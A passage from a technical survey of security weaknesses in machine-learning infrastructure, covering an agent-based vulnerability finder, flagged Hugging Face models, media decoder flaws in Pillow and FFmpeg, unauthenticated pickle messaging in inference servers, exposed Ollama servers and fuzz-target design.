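2. Another agent searches the target. It starts with modules that do the same job as the vulnerable ones, then moves to modules that call them or that they call. It keeps notes outside the language model's limited context so that it doesn't repeat work.
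3. A third agent checks each suspected flaw against the target's code and, where possible, tests it in an isolated container.

The researchers gave InfraScope eight known vulnerabilities and 20 projects to search. They compared it with Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent, running on the same DeepSeek model as InfraScope, and with Vulnhalla, which uses a language model to filter warnings from a static analyzer.

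| Tool | Suspected flaws | Confirmed by the researchers | Tokens used |
|---|---|---|---|
| InfraScope | 31 | 24 (77%) | 52 million |
| Claude Code | 64 | 25 (39%) | 384 million |
| Vulnhalla | 26 | 10 (38%) | 15 million |

InfraScope's main advantage is that people waste less time on false alarms. It raised seven, compared with Claude Code's 39, and found only one fewer real flaw. It still missed 45 of the 69 real flaws the three tools found together, and there may be others that none of them found. It missed many of these because it was limited to three rounds of inspection per project. In one case, it found the missing flaws after eight rounds, at about three times the cost.

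The researchers linked 12 of InfraScope's 24 confirmed findings to the LLaMA-Factory flaw, more than to any other starting point. The 12 findings were in ms-swift, BentoML and Megatron-Bridge. These tools don't simply share the faulty code, which suggests that developers in many projects independently make the mistake of loading models unsafely.

Most of the seven false alarms concerned trust boundaries. For example, InfraScope flagged a notebook tool whose purpose is to run code supplied by its user. An agent can show that data reaches a dangerous function without establishing whether the person supplying the data already has permission to run code.

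InfraScope's total of more than 20 new vulnerabilities includes those found in a separate test on OpenClaw, an agent framework. By publication, developers had acknowledged 11 of the vulnerabilities, which is good evidence that those 11 are real but doesn't mean that users have a fix.

### How projects use models that scanners have flagged

In *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026) studied what happens after a scanner flags a model. They searched public GitHub code for the names of 16,977 Hugging Face models from a database run by the security company Protect AI. They found 3,757 of the models (22.1%) in 5,040 repositories, with 21,313 mentions in total. The models also appeared in 1,239 web applications hosted by Hugging Face.

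These numbers measure possible exposure, and the real danger is probably much smaller. A mention doesn't prove that a program loads the model. The most frequently mentioned one is a tiny test model from Hugging Face, which appears in 350 repositories, mainly for automated testing. Flagged models also aren't necessarily malicious. They include YOLO11 from its developer, Ultralytics, and all the "unsafe" labels that Qin and colleagues checked were false alarms.

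The most common model outside testing is a sentiment classifier, which labels text as positive or negative. It appears in 449 repositories and 82 hosted applications. Others have retrained it into 24 new models, only four of which use safetensors. If a popular model comes as a pickle file, the models built from it often do too.

To see how developers use these models, Nguyen and colleagues examined 1,156 Python files from 817 repositories, leaving out test files. They converted each program into a graph of its structure and data flow, then searched for patterns that recurred around the model's name. They found four:

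| Pattern | What the program does | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Direct use | Passes the model's name straight to a loading function | Easy to find by searching the code |
| Local variable | Stores the name or the downloaded file's path, then loads it | The loading line no longer shows the model's name |
| Helper function | Passes the name through one of the project's own functions | A reviewer has to trace it across functions |
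| Condition | Decides whether to download or load the model | The condition can look like a safety check |

The conditions in the last pattern served purposes such as selecting a model or testing whether a copy was already on disk, and none was a safety check. None of the patterns checked the file's hash or where the model came from.

The researchers then looked for places where a program loaded a flagged model in a way that matched the reported danger, and found 553. Of these, 533 involved unsafe deserialization. In 272 of those, the loading function offered no safeguard, and in the other 261 the developer had left out or disabled an available one. Separately, in 48 uses of Transformers, the developer had explicitly turned on `trust_remote_code`.

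Some of the 553 programs may not be exploitable, because the count includes those that leave `weights_only` or `safe_mode` at its default, and whether the default protects them depends on the installed version. The 48 programs with `trust_remote_code` turned on are clearer evidence, since their developers must have enabled it deliberately. Some of those developers may have read the remote code first, which a study of source files can't detect.

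### Pinning, hashes and signatures

By default, `from_pretrained` uses the newest commit, so the same line of code can load different files on different days. A user can pin the model to a particular commit by giving its identifier. Later changes to the repository then have no effect until the user chooses a new commit.

Pinning would have prevented the race condition in Diffusers, because both parts of the download would have used the same commit. People who had pinned an earlier version would also have avoided the malicious template of November 2026, although those files already contained the trojan. A pin doesn't make the chosen commit safe, and it normally covers only one repository. In the Transformers flaw, the malicious kernel package came from a repository named in the configuration, so pinning the model would not have kept the package's contents from changing.

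A hash is a short fingerprint calculated from a file's bytes. If a company reviews a model and records its hash, its servers can reject any file whose hash differs. Package managers for ordinary software can record hashes in a lockfile, and related tools warn about dependencies with known flaws. Nguyen and colleagues found no mature equivalent for models. Hugging Face recommends pinning but doesn't require it, and its datasets library skips checksums by default to speed up downloads.

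A digital signature shows who published a file as well as whether it has changed. Nguyen and colleagues cite a proposal by Meiklejohn and others to sign models and record how they were made. This would help users detect an impostor or a tampered copy, but an attacker can sign a malicious model too, so users still have to decide whether to trust the publisher.

Nguyen and colleagues also propose warning developers when a program requests a flagged model. Programs built on Keras, TensorFlow, Ultralytics and several other frameworks use the same few Hugging Face download functions, so adding a warning to those functions would reach the developers of many programs. Protect AI's flags would need to be accurate for this to work, since developers who kept getting warnings about official YOLO models would soon ignore the warnings.

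## Data loaders and media decoders

A developer can review a model, pin it to one commit and record its hash before a service starts. These precautions don't work for photos that visitors upload, because the service has to accept files nobody has seen before. Opening them runs a lot of native code, most of it written by people outside the framework's project.

### From a compressed photo to a tensor

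Suppose a visitor sends the photo service a 3 MB JPEG of 4,000 by 3,000 pixels. The service turns it into a tensor roughly as follows:

1. Pillow looks at the first bytes to recognize the format and chooses a parser.
2. The parser reads the width, height and color mode from the header. Pillow reserves 4,000 × 3,000 × 3 = 36 million bytes for the pixels.
3. A C library decompresses the data into that memory.
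4. The script resizes and crops the image, which leaves 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 bytes.
5. torchvision converts each byte to a 4-byte number, which gives the tensor of 602,112 bytes described in the first section.

The visitor controls the format, dimensions, compression settings and any embedded metadata, and the decoder must handle every combination. By step 5, only the pixel values still vary, so most of the dangerous parsing is over before the first operator runs.

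Pillow's *Security* describes how much code an uploaded file can reach. Pillow has more than 40 parsers and about 87 C source files of its own, and it passes data to further C libraries such as libjpeg, libtiff and OpenJPEG. Pillow chooses the parser by the file's content, so a file named `photo.png` can go to the TIFF parser. An application can prevent this by giving Pillow a list of permitted formats.

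Step 2 is risky because a tiny file can declare enormous dimensions. Pillow warns when an image exceeds a set number of pixels and raises an error at twice that number. This check protects memory only if Pillow runs it before allocating memory and repeats it for every frame of an animation. GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Pillow package* includes one flaw where Pillow filled the memory for an animated PNG before checking its size, and another where two multi-frame formats skipped the check after the first frame.

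### Visitors and dataset publishers

An attacker with a malicious model has to persuade a developer to load it, whereas the photo service opens every upload automatically. Training data comes from a different kind of stranger, who can supply more than images:

| | Visitor to a service | Publisher of a dataset |
|---|---|---|
| What they supply | One file at a time, sometimes with a filename or a web address | Many files, labels, arrays and sometimes loading code |
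| Who decides to open it | The service, automatically | A developer who chose the dataset |
| Where a flaw takes effect | The production server | The machines that prepare data and train the model |

A visitor can also repeat an attack as often as the service allows. The publisher of a malicious dataset may get only one attempt against each developer, but a popular dataset reaches many developers.

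### Fifteen flaws in 2017

Xiao and colleagues drew attention to this problem early. They examined three frameworks and counted the packages that each one's sample applications relied on:

| Framework | Lines of code | Dependencies | Unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| TensorFlow 1.2.1 | 887,000 | 97 | Python modules |
| Caffe 1.0 | 127,000 | 137 | Linked system libraries |
| Torch7 | 590,000 | 48 | Lua modules |

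The units differ, so the numbers can't be used to rank the frameworks. Caffe had the least code of its own but depended on well over a hundred libraries.

The researchers list 15 flaws with CVEs, all of them in dependencies. Eleven were in OpenCV, a computer vision library that Caffe and Torch used to read images. Twelve of the 15 could crash or hang a program, and the other three were heap or integer overflows.

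One of the hangs came from NumPy, Python's standard array library. A loop in its padding function never ended if the caller passed an empty array, so a malformed sound file could freeze a popular TensorFlow example that classified city noises.

The most serious demonstration used OpenCV's reader for BMP images. The reader had a 1,024-byte buffer for the image's color palette, enough for 256 colors of 4 bytes each, but it copied as many colors as the file declared without checking that they fit. Xiao and colleagues used a malicious image to open a remote shell through one of Caffe's sample programs. Another BMP flaw let the decoder write outside the image's memory. Xiao and colleagues suggest that an attacker could use such a flaw to overwrite the classifier's answer, though they don't report a working example. OpenCV's developers fixed the second flaw by limiting the width, height and total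 number of pixels before decoding starts.

PyTorch has since largely replaced Caffe and Torch7, and the developers of the affected libraries have patched many of these flaws. Framework developers now also state more explicitly which decoders they trust.

### The formats TensorFlow considers safe

TensorFlow's security policy lists eight formats that the developers consider safe for untrusted data: PNG, BMP, GIF, WAV, RAW, RAW_PADDED, CSV and PROTO. The two RAW formats are plain bytes that TensorFlow reads as numbers, and PROTO means protocol buffers. The developers advise users to sandbox everything else, including anything that goes through tensorflow-io, an add-on that supports more formats. They warn that a malicious video could let an attacker run code.

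The list of safe formats omits JPEG, the usual format for photographs, as well as WebP, TIFF, MP3 and all compressed video. A photo service built on TensorFlow would have to sandbox the JPEG decoder or refuse most of the images its users upload. Under the policy, problems with "data parsing outside of the safe formats" are not vulnerabilities, so memory corruption in TensorFlow's JPEG decoder would apparently not count as one.

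TensorFlow's developers based the list on the security history of the libraries that handle these formats, so a listed format isn't necessarily safe in other software. Xiao and colleagues obtained their shell with a BMP file processed by OpenCV, and another of the 15 flaws they reported was in `wave.py`, Python's own module for WAV files. One of Pillow's recent flaws made it take excessively long to process GIFs with long comments, so a PyTorch developer who uses Pillow can't rely on TensorFlow's list.

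### Pillow's October 2026 release

Pillow 13.0.0, released on 16 October 2026, fixed many flaws. The Hacker News' *Critical Flaw in Python’s Popular Pillow Image Library Allows Code Execution* (2026) reports that none was known to be under attack. The table shows five of the most serious.

| Flaw | What went wrong | What an attack required | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| EPS filename, CVE-2026-112900 | Pillow passed an unchecked filename to another program | Control of the filename, and Ghostscript on the server | Running commands |
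| FlashPix, CVE-2026-112398 | Decoding a tile of the image overflowed a buffer | The optional `olefile` package on the server | Running commands |
| JPEG thumbnail, CVE-2026-112403 | Decoded rows were longer than the buffer | A program that makes thumbnails | Crash |
| TIFF saving, CVE-2026-112393 | Writing the output overflowed a buffer | A program that saves the upload as a compressed TIFF in memory | Crash, and code execution only in combination with something else |
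| Multi-frame images, CVE-2026-96639 | A later frame with wider pixels reused the first frame's memory | A program that reads later frames | Memory corruption |

EPS is a format for printable graphics, and Pillow opens it by running Ghostscript, a separate program that converts EPS files to pixels. The EPS flaw was in how Pillow passed the filename to Ghostscript, so an attacker could exploit it with a harmless picture by choosing the filename. A service that replaces each upload's filename with a random one would not have been exposed.

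FlashPix, an old format for storing one image at several resolutions, was the greater danger to an ordinary upload form, because opening a single malicious file could run the attacker's command, whatever the file's name. The faulty code could run only on servers with `olefile` installed.

The thumbnail flaw is a typical missing size check. To save time, Pillow can have the JPEG library return a reduced image, and it reserves memory for the shorter rows. At half size, a row of 4,000 pixels needs space for only 2,000. With lossless JPEGs, the library returned full-length rows, and Pillow didn't check whether they fit in the reserved memory.

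The photo service would have avoided several of these flaws because it returns only a label, so it never saves a TIFF, and it resizes the decoded image without using Pillow's thumbnail function. If it had also accepted only JPEG and PNG, an upload could not have reached either of the flaws that could let an attacker run commands.

Decoder flaws can also leak memory, and a service that returns images can reveal far more of it than a classifier that returns one of 1,000 labels. GitLab lists TIFF flaws that left old data from the process's memory in the decoded pixels, where a visitor might recover it from a preview or a converted copy.

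Severity ratings are inconsistent here too. Pillow's developers rate the filename flaw moderate because the attacker has to control the filename, but its CVE record lists a score of 9.2 out of 10. Corgea lists 9.8 for the thumbnail flaw, although Pillow's advisory reports only a crash.

### Why Pillow's count rose so quickly

Corgea's list for Pillow includes 59 distinct CVE numbers from 2026 and one from 2025. As with TensorFlow's high counts, the 2026 total probably reflects how hard people were looking for flaws, since the TIFF saving flaw dates from 2013. Anthropic found the thumbnail flaw by using Claude to study open-source software, and a security firm then confirmed it by hand.

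Pillow's developers also ask for less proof than TensorFlow's do. They tell reporters that demonstrating a memory overflow is enough and ask them not to develop it into a working attack. This suits a library whose main purpose is to parse untrusted files, and it means that many of the 59 records describe flaws that nobody has shown to be exploitable.

The evidence of danger is stronger for libwebp, an underlying WebP library that Pillow's packages include. Corgea lists CVE-2023-4863, an out-of-bounds write in libwebp, as part of CISA's catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities, which has no TensorFlow records. However, the known attacks were on other software, such as web browsers.

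Fixes for decoders can also be incomplete. In February 2026, Pillow 12.1.1 added a check to stop Adobe Photoshop (PSD) files from causing writes outside the image. According to the Pillow 12.2.0 release notes, the developers had to correct this check because it did not account for integer overflow.

### Updating the right copy

An updated copy of Pillow can still pass a dangerous file to an old copy of Ghostscript. Khandelwal's *Researchers Demonstrate Ghostscript Sandbox-Escape RCE via Crafted File Uploads in Popular Apps* (The Hacker News, 2026) describes CVE-2026-125396, a flaw in how Ghostscript loads fonts. Ghostscript kept using memory it had already released, and a malicious document could exploit this to turn off the sandbox that stops documents from running commands.

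Random filenames don't protect against this flaw because it depends on the document's contents. The security firm pwn.ai demonstrated it in November 2026 through about ten common applications, including webmail and website upload forms. None of the applications named in the firm's article is a machine-learning service, but the article lists Pillow among the libraries that pass EPS files to Ghostscript, even when a file's name ends in `.png` or `.jpg`.

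Ghostscript's developers had fixed the flaw in version 10.08.0 on 8 September, but Debian 12 still had a vulnerable version in late November. Updating the server's operating system also doesn't update a copy of Ghostscript inside a container.

Pillow uses OpenJPEG to decode JPEG 2000 images. According to GitLab, every prebuilt Pillow package since version 11.1.0 has included a copy of OpenJPEG with an out-of-bounds write. Updating the operating system's OpenJPEG doesn't change Pillow's copy. OpenJPEG's developers had corrected their source code but had not yet published a release with the fix, so Pillow's developers couldn't simply switch to a newer version.

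### Video, audio and GPU decoding

Servers for language models that accept pictures and video also use media decoders. vLLM, a popular program for serving such models, is built on PyTorch. MITRE's *CVE-2026-22778* (2026) describes how an attacker could combine two weaknesses in vLLM.

The first weakness was an error message that Pillow produced when a client sent an invalid image. vLLM returned the message to the client with a memory address in it. Operating systems place a program's data at random addresses so that attackers can't predict where anything is. The leaked address reduced the number of possibilities from about 4 billion to about eight. The second weakness was a buffer overflow in a JPEG 2000 decoder that vLLM reached through OpenCV and FFmpeg, a widely used collection of audio and video decoders. Together, the two weaknesses could let an attacker run code on the server.

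Red Hat's *CVE-2026-22778* rates the flaw critical because an attacker needed no account and only had to send the URL of a malicious video. vLLM fixed it in version 0.14.1. A generic error message would have hidden the memory address but not removed the overflow.

FFmpeg matters to PyTorch users more widely because TorchCodec, PyTorch's library for turning video and audio into tensors, decodes with it. DoNews' *FFmpeg曝高危漏洞CVE-2026-8461，可静默远程执行代码* (2026), a short machine-written news item, reports an out-of-bounds write in FFmpeg's decoder for MagicYUV, a lossless video format. Media programs could trigger it just by generating a preview. FFmpeg 8.1.2 fixes it. Few services need MagicYUV, so leaving out unnecessary decoders would reduce the risk, as it does with Pillow.

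GPU decoding adds another decoder for the same format. torchvision can decode JPEGs with Nvidia's nvJPEG library instead of a CPU library. Fixing a bug in one library doesn't fix it in the other, and outsiders can't inspect nvJPEG's source code for a missing check because Nvidia doesn't publish it.

### Datasets that contain code

A dataset that seems to contain only numbers can include pickled data. NumPy's `.npy` format normally stores a short description followed by raw values, much like safetensors, but it uses pickle for arrays that hold arbitrary Python objects. Since version 1.16.3 (2019), NumPy has loaded such arrays only if the program sets `allow_pickle=True`. A developer who turns this on to open one old file lets the file's publisher run arbitrary code, as the author of a checkpoint loaded without restrictions can.

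The Python version of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 60,000 small images, consists of pickle files. Before loading them, torchvision checks their hashes, which detects later tampering but not a malicious original.

Some publishers used to supply a Python loading script with their data. Hugging Face's datasets library would download and run the script to find and convert the files, at first without requiring the user's approval. Later versions made users allow this with `trust_remote_code`, and version 4.0, released in 2025, removed support for the scripts altogether. Publishers now have to provide data in formats that the library can read without a script. This is safer than a permission setting because users can't approve code that the library is unable to run. Anyone who uses an older version to open an old dataset still risks running a malicious script.

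Ordinary images in a dataset go through the same decoders as a photo uploaded by a visitor, and the dataset's publisher doesn't always control those images. LAION-5B, for example, provides captions and web addresses for billions of images, so whoever runs each website at the time of the download decides what the decoder receives.

Inspecting images by eye gives limited protection. Xiao and colleagues noticed that frameworks and desktop image viewers sometimes parsed the same file differently, so a person checking a training set could approve one picture while the model is trained on another.

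### Worker processes are not sandboxes

Decoding is slow, so PyTorch's `DataLoader` can spread it over several worker processes. A worker decodes a batch of images, puts the tensors in shared memory and sends the main process a pickled message containing their location.

Using pickle to send data from workers to the main process is much less dangerous than loading a stranger's checkpoint, because the program writes the message itself. A photo's pixels are only data in that message and can't become instructions. But if an attacker takes over a worker through a decoder flaw, the main process would unpickle whatever that worker sent. Workers also normally have the same access to files and the network as the main process.

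Pillow's developers first recommend sandboxing, which means running image processing in a restricted process separate from the main application. They list this ahead of updates and lists of permitted formats. For the photo service, the restricted process would need to return only 150,528 bytes of pixels. The main process could check the length and build the tensor without unpickling anything.

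## Network interfaces for distributed training and model serving

PyTorch's data-loading workers exchange pickled messages on one machine, but training or serving a large model often takes several machines, so messages have to cross a network. The receiving machine then needs a way to verify who sent a message, and many frameworks don't provide one.

### What the machines send each other

In the most common form of distributed training, each machine has a copy of the model and processes a different share of the data. Each machine calculates its own gradients, the numbers that determine how to adjust the parameters, and the machines then average these gradients at every training step. For a model with 7 billion parameters, each machine's gradients take up 14 GB at 2 bytes per gradient.

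Servers for language models also exchange tensors. Processing a prompt produces intermediate results, called the KV cache, which the model reuses for every word of its reply. Some operators process prompts on one group of machines and generate replies on another, so the cache must move between them. vLLM's *Security Guide* lists one port for transferring these caches and another for coordinating several copies of a model.

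Frameworks send graphs and Python objects between machines as well as tensors, because tensors don't specify which operations to run on them. A TensorFlow program can send a graph to another machine to run. XGBoost's *Security disclosure* explains that its developers use pickle to share Python objects between machines, for example when a user writes a custom metric. In MXNet, an older framework, training machines sent the code for updating the parameters to other machines as a pickle file, and those machines ran it without validating it, according to Apache MXNet's *Reporting a security vulnerability*. Pickle is convenient for this because it can handle almost any Python object, whereas a fixed schema needs a definition for each kind of message.

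### Channels built for internal networks

PyTorch's developers warn that its distributed features accept connections from anywhere and "execute the workload sent without performing any checks". Anyone who can reach these features over the network can therefore run code with the privileges of the user who started PyTorch. TensorFlow's developers give almost the same warning about `tf.train.Server`, which runs whatever graphs it receives. Both groups intend these features for internal communication only and say they omitted authorization and encryption for performance reasons.

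Performance is a better explanation for the missing encryption than for the missing authorization. Encrypting 14 GB at every training step takes considerable computation, but a server could check a client's identity once, when it connects. That check would keep out a stranger who has only found the port, but not someone who can tamper with the unencrypted traffic.

ModelServer, the default program in TensorFlow Serving, also has no built-in authentication, but it runs only graphs that its operator has already installed, so an unauthenticated client can choose the inputs but not the graph. An earlier version of TensorFlow's policy therefore allowed operators to expose ModelServer to an untrusted network if they had carefully audited its graphs.

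An internal channel is easy to expose by accident. If a server listens only on localhost, only programs on the same machine can connect, but if it listens on all interfaces, any machine that can reach it can try to connect. vLLM let operators specify a private address for cache transfers, but PyTorch's TCPStore, which distributed programs use to share small pieces of information, ignored that address on the server side and listened on all interfaces. According to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-567*, vLLM's developers treated this as a flaw and worked around it, while PyTorch's developers considered the behavior intentional.

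vLLM's developers now advise users to consider any use of PyTorch's distributed package insecure by default. They recommend a firewall that blocks all incoming connections except those to the port for ordinary client requests.

### An advisory that lasted 13 days

PyTorch's remote procedure call (RPC) framework lets one machine call a function on another. On 20 March 2025, the GitHub Advisory Database published *GHSA-4vmg-rw8f-92f9*, a critical advisory about the framework. PyTorch deserialized function calls from the network without verifying them, so an attacker could run code on the machine that coordinates training. The advisory listed no fixed version. GitHub withdrew it on 2 April because it "describes known functionality of PyTorch".

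The withdrawal doesn't mean that the attack fails. An RPC framework is meant to run functions that other machines choose, and PyTorch's developers had documented that theirs doesn't check where requests come from. An administrator who found an RPC port open to a whole company network would still be right to treat it as a serious vulnerability, though in the deployment rather than in PyTorch.

The CVE catalogue has been less consistent. Vulners' *UB:CVE-2024-5480* scores a similar RPC entry 10 out of 10, but the CVE Program later rejected that entry. Another entry, CVE-2024-48063, is still listed, though OSV's *PYSEC-2024-259* (2024) notes that several parties dispute it because the behavior is intended. Debian's *CVE-2024-48063* calls it a "non issue" and records a request to reject it.

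These entries cause work for people who never use RPC. In *1 High-Security vulnerability found in Black Duck scan*, a thread on PyTorch's developer forum, a user describes upgrading from version 2.2.2 to 2.4.1 because a security scanner had reported the RPC problem. The scanner reported it again, and the reply pointed the user to PyTorch's policy. OSV lists CVE-2024-48063 as fixed in 2.5.0, but Debian lists 2.6.0 as vulnerable, and the policy supplied with 2.6.0 still describes the same lack of checks. Upgrading may therefore clear a scanner's warning without making an open port safe.

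### LMCache and pickled messages

LMCache stores KV caches so that vLLM and similar servers don't have to process the same text twice. In its multiprocess mode, it runs as a separate server that other processes reach through ZeroMQ, a messaging library. The security company JFrog disclosed a flaw in this mode, CVE-2026-105192, on 7 October 2026. The Hacker News' *Unpatched Critical LMCache Flaw Lets Unauthenticated Attackers Run Code Remotely* (2026) explains that the server required no authentication and that one kind of message contained pickled data. The server unpickled this data while reading the message, before checking the message's type, so a single message could run the sender's code.

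By default, the server listened only on localhost, which other machines can't reach. But a cache is most useful when several machines share it, and LMCache's own example for Kubernetes, a system for running software on clusters, set the server to listen on all interfaces. The project's official containers also ran LMCache as root, the account with full privileges. JFrog's severity score of 9.8 out of 10 applies to a server that other machines can reach.

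No fix existed on the day of the disclosure. OffSeq's *LMCache* (2026), which reproduces the advisory of 16 October, lists versions from 0.3.9 up to 0.5.5 as affected and 0.5.6 as fixed. The developers replaced pickle with MessagePack, a binary format for plain data, and allowed only listed types. They also bound the example deployments to localhost and stopped running the containers as root.

None of the listed changes adds authentication, so someone who can reach the port might still be able to interfere with the cache, even if they cannot run code. The day before JFrog's disclosure, a GitHub user alleged that LMCache gives unauthenticated clients access to other customers' cached data. LMCache's developers had not confirmed this when The Hacker News reported it.

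### llama.cpp and the empty tensor

llama.cpp has an optional RPC server that lets one computer spread a model's work over several others. The messages describe tensors and operations on them, without any pickled objects. The server has to check that each tensor's data lies inside the memory reserved for it.

In CVE-2026-137567, the server skipped this bounds check when the destination of a copy was an empty tensor. Although an empty tensor has no elements to overrun, the server still carried out the copy and could write the data to memory it should not have changed. Faisal (2026), in *Critical llama.cpp Flaw Lets Attackers Run Code on AI Servers*, reports that an attacker could crash the server or run code on it, and that the server has no built-in authentication. ThreatRoundup's *CVE-2026-137567* (2026) lists builds from b11450 up to but not including b12658 as vulnerable. The fixed build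 came out on 24 November 2026, two days before the security company VulnCheck disclosed the flaw.

The llama.cpp flaw was a missing check in native code, like the operator flaws, except that the attacker could send the tensor's description directly to the server. Replacing pickle with a plain data format, as LMCache's developers did, would not have helped.

The same component had failed in similar ways before. NVD's *CVE-2026-34159 Detail* describes another special case in which the server skipped every bounds check on a tensor. The developers fixed this flaw in build b8492. Lutra Security's *llama.cpp Use-After-Free in RPC GRAPH_RECOMPUTE Handler* (2026) covers a flaw, fixed in build b8585, in which the server reran a stored graph after releasing memory that the graph still used. Limited testing may be one reason for the repeated flaws. *Root Cause*, a researcher's write-up, notes that llama.cpp's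 targets in OSS-Fuzz, Google's fuzzing service for open-source projects, did not include the RPC code.

llama.cpp's developers call the RPC server "fragile and insecure", and llama.cpp's security policy tells users not to run it on untrusted networks. They still fixed these flaws. This is consistent with how GitHub treated PyTorch's RPC framework, because a server that writes outside a tensor's memory isn't working as anyone designed it.

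### The same messaging code in many servers

LMCache's mistake was already well known. Oligo Security's *ShadowMQ* reports that researchers found it in Meta's Llama Stack in 2024 and later in five other inference servers. All six passed data from unauthenticated ZeroMQ connections to pickle. The danger is easy to overlook because PyZMQ, the Python library for ZeroMQ, has a convenience function that receives and unpickles a message in one step.

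Copying between projects explains part of the pattern. The vulnerable file in SGLang begins with the comment "Adapted from vLLM", and Modular's server borrowed from both projects. The table shows how the developers had responded by November 2025, when The Hacker News (2025) covered the findings.

| Project | Response |
|---|---|
| Llama Stack (Meta) | Replaced pickle with JSON |
| vLLM | Made a newer engine without the flaw the default |
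| TensorRT-LLM (Nvidia) | Added message authentication |
| Max Server (Modular) | Replaced pickle with MessagePack |
| SGLang | Incomplete fixes |
| Sarathi-Serve (Microsoft) | No fix |

Nvidia's fix uses an HMAC, a code that the sender calculates from the message and a secret key. The receiver can reject a message with the wrong code before deserializing it. This blocks attackers who don't have the key, but an attacker who takes over one machine in the cluster may obtain it. JSON and MessagePack give more lasting protection against code execution because ordinary messages in these formats can't specify a function to call.

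Researchers have since found ZeroMQ connections that feed pickle in three more projects, which makes nine:

- LMCache, as described above.
- LMDeploy, where the code checked that a message had the right type only after unpickling it. VulnCheck's *LMDeploy Remote Code Execution via Unsafe Pickle Deserialization* lists versions from 0.9.2 up to, but not including, 0.16.0 as affected.
- KTransformers, where one mode listened on all interfaces. OSV's *CVE-2026-26210* (2026) lists versions through 0.5.3.

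LightLLM had nearly the same flaw but received its data over WebSocket, a web protocol, according to INCIBE's *CVE-2026-26220*. The records don't show whether these four projects copied code from the first six or made the mistake independently.

The flaw also recurred within projects. vLLM had fixed another case, in a feature for sharing KV caches through Mooncake, two months before its entry in Oligo's timeline (INCIBE's *CVE-2025-29783* (2025)). In 2026, Orca Security reported two new cases in SGLang, both with a score of 9.8. They affected only servers with optional modules turned on, so an ordinary text-only server was not exposed.

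### Reaching a port instead of persuading a user

An attacker who can reach one of these ports can act at any time, without waiting for someone to load a file. But a firewall can block a direct connection to an internal port and still let a checkpoint through in an ordinary download.

An attacker can also combine a malicious model file with a network attack. If loading a downloaded checkpoint runs malicious code on one machine in a training cluster, the attacker can send messages from inside the internal network. PyTorch's distributed features would accept those messages, which could give the attacker control of the whole cluster.

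A firewall doesn't stop attacks that arrive through the port for ordinary requests. Before version 0.30.0, a single client request with a malformed value could crash vLLM if it was using LMCache's multiprocess mode. The Hacker News reports that this flaw (CVE-2026-105756) allowed denial of service but not code execution.

Even localhost isn't always private, because a browser on the same machine can connect to it. Ray, a framework for running Python and machine-learning work across many machines, had an unreliable check for blocking browser requests. A malicious website could therefore use a developer's browser to reach Ray and run code (CVE-2025-62593). SC Media's *Critical vulnerability in Ray framework allows remote code execution* (2026) reports that CISA confirmed active attacks in August 2026 and gave US federal agencies three days to install the fix, version 2.52.0. The confirmed attacks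 are stronger evidence of danger than anything in the TensorFlow records, although the victim had to open a web page.

### How many servers are exposed

*InferD* (Hammouchi and Lenzini, 2026) argues that exposure is a predictable result of how developers ship AI serving software. They assume a trusted network and leave it to operators to provide one, while the instructions for sharing a server often tell operators to open it to every network interface. The researchers set up decoy servers that imitate such software without running anything. Three sources sent the decoys a program for stealing cloud credentials, so at least some attackers look for these servers.

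The best measurement covers Ollama, a popular program for running language models, whose network interface has no built-in authentication. In *Ollama in the Wild*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) scanned public IPv4 addresses every day for a year and counted those that gave a valid Ollama response. The daily count rose from 10,473 in February 2025 to 16,059 a year later. Anyone who finds one of these servers may be able to use its computing power or delete its models.

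The researchers saw 152,137 addresses over the year, about a quarter of them on only one day. That total somewhat overstates the number of servers, because a server can change its address.

Hou, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild*, give much higher figures. They found 320,102 public services across 15 programs in April 2025, including 155,423 for Ollama, 6,077 for vLLM and 4,234 for llama.cpp. Xu and colleagues' highest daily count for Ollama, recorded five days later, was 16,821, about a ninth as many. Hou and colleagues relied on a commercial search index, which may have included servers that were no longer online. The daily scans are therefore better evidence of how many servers an attacker could reach at one time.

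Neither study counts the internal ports affected by the flaws in LMCache and llama.cpp's RPC server. Oligo Security found thousands of ZeroMQ connections open to the internet, but many kinds of software use ZeroMQ, and the company identified only some of the connections as inference servers. The number of exposed PyTorch training clusters is also unknown.

Exposed servers rarely seem to get updates. For five Ollama vulnerabilities, Xu and colleagues found that between 0.43% and 2.90% of the addresses with a vulnerable version later ran a fixed one. Some owners may have updated after their address changed, which the scans would have missed. Most of the improvement came from old addresses disappearing and new ones appearing with newer software.

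## How fuzz targets are designed for each entry point

Exposed servers rarely get updates, so it is important to find flaws before a release. Fuzzing found many of the operator flaws and some of the parser flaws in the earlier sections. A fuzzer can run hundreds of tests a second, but someone must first write the fuzz target, and the target determines which flaws the fuzzer can find.

### The three jobs of a fuzz target

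A coverage-guided fuzzer, as described in the first section, mutates byte strings and keeps those that reach new branches of the code. For each string, the fuzz target has three jobs:

1. It turns the string into whatever the code under test needs, such as a file or two tensors.
2. It calls the code.
3. It judges whether the result was wrong, sometimes with the help of a tool running alongside it.

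Testers compile the library with extra instructions that record which branches run, so that the fuzzer can recognize new ones. They often compile the target and the library into one program, because calling a function is much faster than starting a new process for every test.

A fuzzer can get past a parser's checks in far fewer attempts if it keeps the strings that reach new branches. Suppose a parser compares the first four bytes of a file with a fixed marker, one byte at a time. A fuzzer that tried random strings would need about 256^4, or 4.3 billion, attempts to get past the marker. A coverage-guided fuzzer keeps the first string with a correct first byte, then works on the second byte, and so on. If it always changed the right byte, it would need about 4 × 256 = 1,024 attempts.

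The design of a target depends mostly on the entry point:

| Entry point | What the bytes become | What can count as a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Tensor operations | Data types, shapes, values and settings | A crash, a memory error or a wrong result |
| Model files | The file itself | A crash, a memory error or an unexpected Python exception |
| Images and audio | The file itself | The same, or a decoder that never finishes |
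| Requests to a server | A series of requests with their timing | A crash, a stall or an answer that changes without a good reason |

### Why random bytes make better files than arguments

The documentation of Skia, an open-source graphics library, distinguishes "binary fuzzers", which depend strongly on a data format, from "API fuzzers". An image decoder needs a binary fuzzer. The fuzz target can pass the fuzzer's bytes to the decoder almost unchanged, because users could upload any string of bytes and the decoder should handle all of them. Testers usually give the fuzzer some valid files to start from, as in the 24-hour test of GGUF parsing, so that the modified files reach code beyond the first few checks.

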